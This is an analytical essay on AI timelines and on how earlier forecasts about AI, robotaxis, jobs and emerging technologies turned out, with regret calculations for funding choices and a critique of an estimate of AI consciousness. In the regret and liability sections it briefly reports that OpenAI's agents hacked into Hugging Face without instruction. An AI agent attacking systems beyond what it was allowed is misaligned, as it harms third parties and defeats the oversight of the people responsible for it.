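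Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that AI's effects will take decades. They distinguish inventing a method from developing products, and both from the slower process of organisations changing how they work to use those products. Hospitals, for example, adopted a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases. One of the signs it relied on was that a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. Mistakes like this make people cautious about using AI where errors could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence of how much people rely on AI today.

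Slow adoption offers little protection against misuse. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly, but thinks its dangers may justify stopping companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor, replying in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), agree that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They say their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

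They think defenders often have the advantage in cybersecurity. Software that finds security flaws far faster than a person has been freely available for years, and defenders have made better use of it than attackers because they have fuller access to their own systems. They recommend guarding against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. They think restricting the best models would gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download are not far behind.

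They do not claim the transition will be smooth. Early internet attacks did billions of dollars of damage before defences caught up, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites. Schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. Governments have also been slow to act, even where the two sides agree. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that they had yet to see the American federal government take concrete action on transparency or auditing.

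Resilience helps less when recovery is impossible. A hospital can prepare to restore its records after a cyberattack, but that sort of preparation would be of little use if people permanently lost control of AI. Early warning might still help if it came in time for someone to act.

### Existential risk from ordinary harms

Some present harms may contribute to existential risk, which would give people with very different timelines a reason to work on the same problems. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a sudden takeover by superintelligent AI with an accumulative route to catastrophe. In the second, manipulation, surveillance, insecure systems and economic disruption gradually weaken societies until they cannot withstand a shock they would once have survived.

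*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes the related argument that AI no more capable than today's could be an existential risk factor. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, without necessarily being one itself. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it might lead them to use nuclear or biological weapons. Like Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen worry about the effects of believing in an AI race, which could include armed conflict. Surveillance systems give governments more power over their citizens, and some technology companies are powerful enough to resist regulation. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its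 search engine from the country.

If this is right, people working on surveillance or disinformation may be reducing existential risk even if nobody ever builds AGI. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer it as a hypothesis, and they describe how one problem could lead to another without estimating how likely that is. Almost any social harm could weaken a society's ability to cope with a crisis, so the argument does little to show which harms matter most. It is also easy to overestimate the likelihood of long causal chains. If a harm can cause a catastrophe only through five further steps, and each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance that it will do so is only about 3%.

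### Choosing by regret

The trustees could compare the options as follows. The numbers in this example are invented. "Early" means advanced AI arrives soon, and "late" means it arrives much later or never.

| Strategy | Score if early | Score if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare only for early arrival | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Work only on present harms | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Shared measures, such as incident reporting and audit capacity | 70 | 50 | 30 |

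Regret is the difference between a strategy's score and the best score available in the same future. If AI comes early, the shared measures score 70 where preparation would have scored 100, so the regret is 30. If it comes late, they score 50 where work on present harms would have scored 60, so the regret is 10. The largest regret is therefore 30 for the shared measures, compared with 50 for preparing only for early arrival and 100 for working only on present harms. The minimax regret rule selects the strategy whose largest regret is smallest, so the trustees would choose the shared measures. They can apply this rule without agreeing on how likely early arrival is.

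Expected value does require one. If *p* is the probability of early arrival, the expected scores are

- preparing only for early arrival: 100*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 90*p*
- working only on present harms: 60(1 − *p*) = 60 − 60*p*
- shared measures: 70*p* + 50(1 − *p*) = 50 + 20*p*.

The shared measures beat work on present harms if *p* is above 0.125, and they beat preparation for early arrival if *p* is below about 0.57. At *p* = 0.3, for example, their expected score is 56, compared with 42 for present harms and 37 for early preparation. Work on present harms is better than the shared measures at *p* = 0.05, and early preparation is better at *p* = 0.8.

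The trustees can also divide the money. If each score is proportional to spending, the split that minimizes the largest possible regret puts five sevenths into shared measures and two sevenths into preparing for early arrival. That regret is about 21, so even a cautious trustee has some reason to pay for work that would be useful only if AI came early.

The result depends heavily on the shared measures' score of 70 in the early case. If they scored less than 50, their largest regret would be more than 50, and the same rule would favour preparing only for early arrival. Incident reporting could well do worse than its supporters hope. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report certain incidents, but the duty has key limitations, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the institute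 urged reading the law according to its purpose, so that similar incidents would be reported. A reporting rule that misses such attacks would deserve a much lower score.

### The forecasts that remain

Anyone who chooses the shared measures by expected value is still making a forecast, though a loose one: that the probability of early arrival lies between 12.5% and 57%. Two people who put the probability at 20% and 50% can both choose these measures without settling their disagreement, but someone who puts it at 5% or 80% does not have this reason to choose them. The range also depends on the scores, which are partly guesses too.

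The regret rule only partly avoids the problem. It gives full weight to the early case however unlikely that case is, so the trustees must first decide whether early arrival is probable enough to include in the table. *Radical Optionality*, which argues for keeping governments' options open across many scenarios, states as its first assumption that there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years. Stix and Maas likewise acknowledge that their proposal assumes some urgency. Caleb Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, remarks that people buy a fire extinguisher even if they do not expect their house to burn down. That is a good argument for buying an extinguisher because extinguishers are cheap, but a householder thinking of rebuilding in stone would want to know how likely a fire was.

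Lazar relies on a forecast when he places transformative AI within the technological horizon. He thinks there is a non-trivial chance that it will arrive within a decade. In that case it would probably resemble present systems, come from the companies that now lead the field, and enter a society much like ours. If it arrived in 2060, we could not safely assume any of this. By his own test, the ethics of transformative AI would then be neither feasible nor urgent. His decision about which hazards are worth analysing therefore depends on the date, even though his analysis of a particular hazard does not.

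Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar difficulty. They decline to give probabilities, but they describe slow change as the median outcome and reject some policies on that basis. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes six claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly. This disagreement matters little for incident reporting but a great deal for policies that would help in one future and do harm in the other. Derek Thompson (2026) thinks the most urgent arguments about AI policy depend on whether AI is normal.

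A halt to training is one such policy. Suppose it would score 180 if advanced AI came early and −100 if it came late, because it would have needlessly delayed useful technology. Adding it to the table raises the best early score to 180, so the largest regret is now 110 for the shared measures, 80 for preparing for early arrival and 160 for the halt. Under the rule, the trustees should now prepare for early arrival, although none of the original scores has changed and they are not going to choose the halt. They would therefore have to agree on which policies to consider before using the rule, and somebody who thought a halt absurd would probably object to including it.

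Publishing the weights of powerful models divides people in the same way. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Narayanan and Kapoor support publication because it increases competition, gives more people the tools to defend themselves, and lets outside researchers study safety. If AI remains a normal technology, keeping the weights secret would concentrate power in a few companies. But they admit that publication might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They therefore leave publication out of their "no regret" policies and advise governments to pursue it cautiously while preparing to change course.

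A government that changed course could stop later releases, but it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. Delaying each release by a year would give defenders time to prepare and still let outsiders study the model eventually. But a year is a long time to keep a useful tool from the public if AI is a normal technology, and may be far too short if it is not. Legislators setting the delay will need some view about which is more likely.

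## How past forecasts fared, and the ethics built on them

A legislator who has to guess whether advanced AI will come early or late might first ask how accurate earlier guesses were. People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s. Ethicists have also based a fair amount of work on forecasts about technology, and some of it is now old enough to compare with what happened.

### Ninety-five predictions and one spreadsheet column

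The best-known attempt to check old predictions about AI is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They had a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for AI with human-level abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor had given a range, and the two then compared experts with everyone else. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 lay predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing.

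That conclusion rested on a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, explained that the column Armstrong and Sotala had used to separate experts from non-experts in their public data actually recorded how each person arrived at a prediction. "Expert authority" was one of the possible entries, so an AI researcher who gave reasons for a date could therefore count as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error, but Sarma and colleagues still quoted the original finding in 2026 without the correction.

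Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's field. AGI researchers put AGI 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of their predictions and more than 75 years ahead in 8%. For other AI researchers the figures were 27% and 23%, and for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists they were 13% and 50%. The data are sparse, but the groups seem to differ. AGI researchers may expect AGI soonest because they know most about it, or they may have chosen the work because they already expected it soon.

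Two other results do not depend on the faulty column. About a third of all the predictions fell 16 to 25 years ahead, which is close enough to matter to the predictor's career but too far off to be proved wrong soon. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just before they expect to die, in time to save them. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

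Published predictions are a skewed sample because someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to announce it than someone who expects nothing for a century. In the 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, surveyed computer scientists, most of whom did not expect human-level AI by 2014. They were right, but the database apparently counted the whole survey as one prediction.

Armstrong and Sotala had another reason to expect poor forecasts. Research on expert judgement suggests that people judge well when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, which nobody forecasting AGI has been able to do. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished grind, which is work of a familiar kind, from insight, which is having a new idea. People are fairly good at estimating how long grind will take, but not when an insight will come. Extrapolating from computing power assumes that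 AGI only requires grind, so the forecaster has to show that no new insight is needed. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, found explicit models more reliable than expert judgement, since a model's assumptions are at least visible. Sarma and colleagues also rate trends in computing power and investment among the most reliable signals, but warn that computing power, though necessary for AGI, may not be sufficient.

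### Asking the researchers

AI Impacts reduces the skew by surveying researchers who have published at leading AI conferences, whether or not they have ever made a public prediction. In 2016, its 352 respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. In 2022, 738 respondents put the date at 2060, and in October 2023, 2,778 respondents put it at 2047. The forecast moved only one year earlier in the six years to 2022, then thirteen years earlier over the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

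AI Impacts published the newest results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title indicates that the expected arrival of advanced AI moved earlier. The researchers answered in 2024, so their answers predate most of the progress that a reader in 2026 would want them to consider.

The 2023 survey also shows how much a forecast date can depend on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the survey's results, including two forecasts of what looks like nearly the same event. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, which the survey called full automation of labour, and their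 answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to economic deployment, which they say full automation requires. But AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Occupations are also made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could do every job, and the date for full automation should be no later than the date for such machines. More likely, the two questions brought different things to mind. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and had named the occupation they thought machines would take over last, which probably made them think of obstacles. An adviser on unemployment could cite the survey for either date, although the 69-year gap probably reflects the wording of the questions more than the economy.

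The survey's dates are also less like a typical researcher's opinion than they appear. AI Impacts asked some people how likely the event was by certain years, and asked others in which year its probability would reach certain levels. It then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reaches 50% in 2047, but individuals disagreed enormously. AI Impacts says of AI predictions in general that if they are spread over a century, many must be inaccurate, though the distribution as a whole may still be informative. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces a new analysis by Tom Adamczewski, whose open code lets anyone combine the answers differently.

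### The dates in 2026

Three other groups revise their published forecasts more often. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record on short-range questions. Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, uses a model and its members' judgement. The institute's figures come from "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026), the Metaculus dates from its July 2026 question list, and the last two from the "Q1 2026 Timelines Update" by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead (April 2026).

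| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes several tests, including a Turing test, a school maths exam and a video game | August 2028 |
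| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes harder tests, including a long Turing test, programming problems and assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo | AI able to do all of a leading AI company's coding | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland | The same | Mid-2030 |

The institute's median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, a condition that is easy to overlook. Its median expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by then, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly half of 80%, or 40%. The date by which AGI is more likely than not must therefore be later than 2050. Sarma and colleagues point out that Metaculus questions need criteria that somebody can check, which tends to narrow the event and make the forecast date earlier.

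In 2020, the Metaculus forecast for AGI was about 2070, fifty years away. By early 2026 it was about 2033, seven years away. The two trustees' timelines, fifty years and five, differ by about as much. Forecasters should revise their estimates when they learn something, but if they could have foreseen that they would keep revising in the same direction, they should have made a larger revision at the start.

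Conditional forecasts may be more useful to anyone setting priorities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% on the assumption that AI did better than human researchers on month-long research projects. Even a foundation that trusts neither group can learn from this to watch how AI performs on such projects.

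People can also agree that a danger is urgent while disagreeing about when it will arrive. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed on basic questions of timing, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at companies. The sample is small, and the interviewees had agreed to talk about this subject.

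Nobody can yet score these forecasts of AGI, because AGI has not arrived by any widely accepted definition. Only the short-term, well-defined questions have answers so far, and Sarma and colleagues add that success on those may not carry over to long-term, vague ones.

### Too slow on tests, too fast on society

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests of ability. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected the best system to score about 13% by mid-2022, but it scored about 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and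 Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that its median expert still seemed to be underestimating progress substantially.

Some of the surprise may be due to contamination, meaning that test questions were in the models' training data. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options in the MMLU test 57% of the time, which suggests that its training data may have included the questions. But contamination cannot explain the Olympiad results, because those problems were new.

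Underestimating AI progress can leave people unprepared. The researchers in the 2016 survey expected machines to write high-school essays by about 2026, but ChatGPT could do it in late 2022. New York City's schools blocked it in January 2023 and reversed the decision four months later. An education authority that had taken even the late forecast seriously could have spent the years after the survey reconsidering the purpose of homework.

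Forecasts of how AI would change work have often predicted change too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI now reads many scans, but hospitals still want more radiologists than they can find. Training a radiologist takes about a decade, so if medical schools had followed his advice, the shortage would be much worse and they could not have corrected the mistake quickly.

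Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). In May the company had put the share at over 80%, so his prediction came true at his own company about a year late. More code does not always mean that people finish sooner. Sarma and colleagues report a controlled trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now old, but the programmers' misjudgement is a reason to distrust any forecast based on how helpful people say AI is.

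*AI 2027* is unusual in making enough dated claims to be graded. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative ones were on schedule. In the scenario, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take about 35 months, until March 2028. It is not ideal that the forecasters graded themselves, but they did publish an unflattering number. A one-year error is also small compared with the decades between some of the dates in the table.

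If this pattern continues, misuse of a new ability may come earlier than experts expect, while harms that depend on thousands of employers reorganising their work will probably come later than the technology's developers expect. A forecast that gives only a single date for AGI doesn't show this difference in timing.

### Nordmann's examples after nineteen years

Several of the examples Nordmann criticised in 2007 came with dates or proposals for action, so we can see how they turned out.

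Progress in brain–computer communication is the easiest to measure. According to the workshop minutes he quoted, it might reach the speed of natural speech, about 6,000 bits a minute, by 2020. The best published system around 2020 let a paralysed man produce about 90 characters a minute by imagining handwriting. That is roughly 720 bits a minute, eighteen times the 2006 rate of 40 but only an eighth of the target. In 2023 two American teams reported interfaces that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, still only around half the speed of conversation.

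These systems decode the signals a person produces when trying to move a hand or mouth, so they do not refute Nordmann's objection that nobody had found thoughts in the brain. But they have come closer to the privacy problem than he expected. In 2025 researchers at Stanford and elsewhere decoded sentences that volunteers with implants only imagined saying, with an accuracy of up to 74%, and found that an implant could also pick up some inner speech that a person had not meant to share. They tested a remedy that keeps the system from decoding anything until the user thinks of a password. Nordmann's opponents can say that the privacy question was real after all. He could reply that the engineers noticed the problem and tested a remedy in the same study, and did not need twenty years of warning to do so.

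The futurologist Ian Pearson and others correctly predicted that machines would become more independent, but the ethicists chose the wrong question about who should be liable for what machines do. Pearson proposed changing criminal codes to hold the machines themselves responsible. In 2017 the European Parliament similarly asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that would have to compensate for any damage they caused. The Commission never proposed such a law. The European Union instead revised its law on defective products in 2024 to cover software, which makes companies liable. That same year, Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own words. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misled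 about a refund.

The useful question is which person or company should be liable when an AI causes harm, and it is getting harder to answer. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. To assign blame for such an attack, a court would have to decide what the company should have foreseen, and research on whether a robot can deserve punishment would give it little help with that.

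Molecular manufacturing means building things atom by atom with tiny machines. In the debate Nordmann criticised, people imagined it arriving within 20 to 50 years, followed by global abundance and a reorganised economy. Chemists have built molecular motors, and three won a Nobel Prize for molecular machines in 2016, but nobody has a machine that can assemble ordinary goods this way. Counted from 2007, the forecast runs from 2027 to 2057, so it is not yet wrong, and the ethical work was at best early. However, molecular manufacturing raised the question of how to share wealth that hardly anyone has to work for, which people now ask about AI. A 2007 argument about who should own the molecular factories might need only modest changes to apply to AI.

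Predictions of unlimited life extension have fared worst. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, still has the longest life on record. Nordmann quotes a *Guardian* article whose most conservative scenario was a life expectancy of 110 and routine brain implants within 30 years. That deadline is about ten years away, and life expectancy in the longest-lived countries is around 85. The stronger claim, that anyone who opposes research into immortality is complicit in murder, had no date, so failure to achieve immortality can't count against it.

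These four cases are not a fair basis for judging speculative ethics as a whole, because Nordmann picked examples he found incredible. He also picked Bostrom's remark that human-level AI might well exist by 2050, which has held up much better. A reader who applied Nordmann's standards consistently in 2007 would have dismissed Bostrom's remark along with immortality.

### The car that has to choose

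In June 2016 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Each scenario offered two outcomes. The car might, for instance, stay on course and hit three elderly pedestrians, or swerve into a barrier and kill its young passengers. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that they had collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, though the last was much weaker in a group of mainly Asian countries.

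Awad and colleagues wrote that people would let machines make such decisions "any time now". Companies had made similar forecasts. In 2016 Ford promised driverless cars for ride-hailing by 2021, and John Zimmer, a co-founder of Lyft, said that most of its rides would be in self-driving cars within five years. Both dates were wrong, and driverless cars came later and in fewer places than the industry had promised. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020 and provided about 15 million rides in 2025.

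Driverless cars raised mostly different questions from those in the Moral Machine. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but still struck her. It then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a collision, and dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its regulator said the company had not disclosed the dragging at first. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report. The moral failures were in what the car did after the crash and what the company told officials, and the Moral Machine had no scenario for either.

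Cities have had to decide how much evidence of safety to require from robotaxis, and who should check it. Firefighters in San Francisco complained that the cars blocked their engines. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, and that month a power cut left many of them stuck at dark traffic lights. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If that is right, delaying robotaxis leads to avoidable deaths, but much of the analysis comes from Waymo, which wants to expand.

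None of the best-known robotaxi crashes has depended on a choice between victims. A car usually brakes if it detects a danger in time, and it cannot make a choice about a danger it doesn't detect. It can rarely determine anyone's age or social status, and Germany's ethics commission on automated driving said in 2017 that cars should not choose victims by such features.

Jean-François Bonnefon, who worked on the research, and his colleagues have a reasonable defence. They argue that the real dilemma is statistical. A car that leaves more room for a lorry on one side may leave less for a cyclist on the other, and over millions of journeys this affects who gets hurt. Preferences about extreme cases might help with such decisions. But an engineer designing a car to share out small risks fairly would need to know what people think of a 1% change in a cyclist's danger, and the website's questions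 did not cover this.

The forecast dates were wrong, but correct dates would not have helped much. Even if ethicists had known that robotaxis would carry passengers in 2020, they would not have known to study crash reports and fire engines. They would more likely have learned that from traffic engineers, emergency crews and records of crashes involving human drivers, all available in 2016.

### Forty-seven per cent of jobs

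In 2013 two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation. Machine-learning researchers at an Oxford workshop first judged whether computers could do each of 70 occupations, given enough data. Frey and Osborne then trained an algorithm on those answers and on official descriptions of the work, such as how much originality or dexterity it requires. They used the algorithm to estimate the probability of computerisation for 702 occupations, and counted those above 70% as high risk.

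The figure was an estimate of what machines could do, perhaps within "a decade or two". It was not a prediction of unemployment, since it left out wages, regulation, new jobs and how many employers would buy the machines. Frey and Osborne have complained that readers took it for one. A 2016 study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, examined individual workers' tasks and put the share of jobs at high risk at 9%. Many people in an occupation rated high-risk spend part of the day on tasks a computer could not do, such as dealing with customers.

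People cited the 47% to support policies as different as a universal basic income and a tax on robots. In December 2016 a White House report quoted both the 47% and the 9% and recommended better education, more training and stronger unemployment insurance. Of these policies, unemployment insurance depends least on the forecast, because it helps people who lose their jobs for any reason. A tax on robots depends on it much more, and also on the assumption that the machines replacing people would be robots.

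The 2013 forecast was for ten to twenty years ahead, which means 2023 to 2033. So far computers have displaced far fewer than half of American workers, and more Americans have jobs than in 2013. The forecast's ranking of occupations looks more doubtful than its total. Frey and Osborne gave software developers and writers each about a 4% chance of computerisation, and both are now among the occupations in which AI does the most work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that by November 2026, AI agents at OpenAI's research organisation were doing 5.7 days of work for every day of human labour. After 2013 many politicians and teachers advised young people to learn to code, and the ranking seemed to support that advice.

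AI may be starting to affect the labour market. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford updated their study of American payroll data in August 2026 and found no widespread displacement. But employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. High interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies may explain part of the gap. A Danish study that Sarma and colleagues cite found hardly any effect, but its data end in early 2024.

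Forecasters still measure what AI could do more readily than what employers will do with it. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues collected more than 60,000 of experienced workers' evaluations of AI on over 6,000 text-based tasks from American job descriptions. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

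This is better evidence than a workshop's opinions, but it has the same gap, because success means work of minimally sufficient quality, and an employer who has to check everything may prefer to keep the employee. Mertens and colleagues also find that AI abilities have risen steadily across many tasks instead of jumping in a few. If job losses follow the same pattern, governments will have some warning, but workers will have fewer safe occupations to retrain for.

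Frey and Osborne's forecast may therefore be partly wrong, though its deadline has not passed. Readers made the larger mistake when they used its figure as an estimate of how many people would lose their jobs, which it did not measure.

### What would count as success

A few examples chosen after the event cannot settle whether ethics based on forecasts is worth the effort. Someone would have to keep a record from the start, listing each forecast with its date and probability, the predicted harm, and the measure that ethicists recommended. Later entries would show whether anyone adopted the measure, what it cost, and how people fared in places that adopted it compared with similar places that did not. The comparison matters because a warning can lead people to prevent the harm, which makes the forecast look wrong.

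The record would also have to include the failures, because anyone who saw only the successful projects would approve of a programme whether or not it was worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foundation funds ten projects on future harms, each with money that would have removed 40 units of present harm, or 400 units in total. If two of the harms arrive and preparation removes 250 units of each, the programme removes 500 units and is worthwhile, even though the other eight projects achieved nothing. If only one arrives, the programme removes 250 units, which is less than the same money would have removed from present harms.

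The record should also include harms that nobody prepared for. If forecasters had foreseen most of them and ethicists had ignored them, this would favour paying more attention to forecasts. If forecasters had missed most of them, it would favour general preparations such as incident reporting. For each disappointment, the record should show whether the forecast was wrong, the forecast was late, or the question was badly chosen, because the remedies differ. Better forecasting would help with the first two. The mistakes about robotaxis and machine liability came from badly chosen questions, and people who knew more about fire engines or courts might have prevented them.

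No such record exists for AI. The grading of *AI 2027* is a small start. Its forecasters wrote down dated predictions and later graded them, but they didn't grade any advice that people had based on those predictions.

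## How probable a future must be to create duties now

Even perfectly accurate forecasts cannot settle how likely a harm must be before people have a duty to prepare for it. Some writers hold that people must take a grave harm seriously if they cannot rule it out. Others, such as Nordmann, want positive evidence first. The first rule would have people preparing for almost every grave harm they can imagine, because few can be ruled out. The second can mean starting too late if the remedy takes a long time to prepare. Most proposals fall between the two.

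Under a minimum-probability rule, people may ignore a harm less likely than some threshold, but must give some weight to a more likely one. Precautionary principles vary in strength. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under a much stronger version, people must treat a harm as certain once it is likely enough to count at all.

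Suppose a harm of 10,000 units has a 1% chance of happening, and preventing it would cause a loss of 200 units. Under the strong precautionary principle, prevention is justified because 10,000 is more than 200. Under expected value, it is not, because 1% of 10,000 is 100. Under a threshold of one in a thousand, people must consider the harm because its probability is high enough, but the threshold does not determine what they should do about it.

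These rules apply to a probability regardless of where it came from, whereas people who demand positive evidence want to know its source. An engineer who tests 100,000 valves and sees 100 fail can put the chance of failure at 0.1%. A philosopher who multiplies ten guesses may also get 0.1%, and under a threshold the two figures count the same.

### One chance in a thousand

In their 2023 paper "Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030", the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that people have a duty to give some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious (having subjective experience). They also argue, by multiplying ten guessed probabilities, that some AI systems will have such a chance by 2030. If both claims are right, people will owe those systems some consideration by then and should start preparing now.

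Sebo and Long support the first claim with familiar cases such as drunk driving, which is wrong even though most drunk drivers would get home without hurting anyone. They count a chance as non-negligible if it is at least one in a thousand. This is a concession to sceptics, because philosophers who set such thresholds usually put them lower, between one in ten thousand and one in ten quadrillion.

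For the second claim, they list features that consciousness might require. They multiply the chance that a feature is necessary by the chance that no AI system will have it by 2030, which gives the chance that it will be an obstacle. For instance, they put the chance that consciousness requires recurrent processing (feedback loops between neurons) at 70%, and the chance that AI will lack it at 80%, so the chance of an obstacle is 56%. They then multiply together the chances that each feature is *not* an obstacle:

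(1 − 0.80) × (1 − 0.07)² × (1 − 0.49)⁴ × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.375) × (1 − 0.675) ≈ 0.00105.

The 80% is for biology, meaning a living substrate or functions that only living things can perform, which they assume AI will certainly lack. Having a body and perceiving one's surroundings get 7% each. Self-awareness, agency, a "global workspace" that shares information across the whole system, and the ability to represent one's own mental states get 49% each. The list also includes recurrent processing, a model of one's own attention, at 37.5%, and anything the list has missed, at 67.5%.

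The result is about 0.105%, just above the threshold. Sebo and Long think the real chance is much higher. They chose these inputs to show how sceptical a person could be and still have to give AI some consideration. The table shows how the result changes with different inputs.

| Inputs | Chance of conscious AI by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Sebo and Long's illustration | 0.105% |
| Biology 81% instead of 80% | 0.099% |
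| Biology 98% | 0.010% |
| Biology 50% | 0.26% |
| The four 49% features count as a single obstacle | 0.79% |
| Biology 50%, and 25% for each obstacle except body and perception | 5.8% |

A one-point change brings the result below the threshold only because the other inputs are so pessimistic. With the other inputs from the last row, someone would have to be more than 99% sure that consciousness requires biology to get a result below the threshold. The calculation also assumes that the obstacles are independent. Self-awareness and representing one's own mental states overlap a good deal, so a system that has one probably has the other, which raises the result. If some features tended to exclude each other, the result would be lower.

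This figure is the chance that *some* AI system will be conscious, but the duty concerns particular systems. If the 0.1% were divided equally among ten rival designs, only one of which could be conscious, each would have a 0.01% chance and fall below the threshold.

### What 67 experts expected

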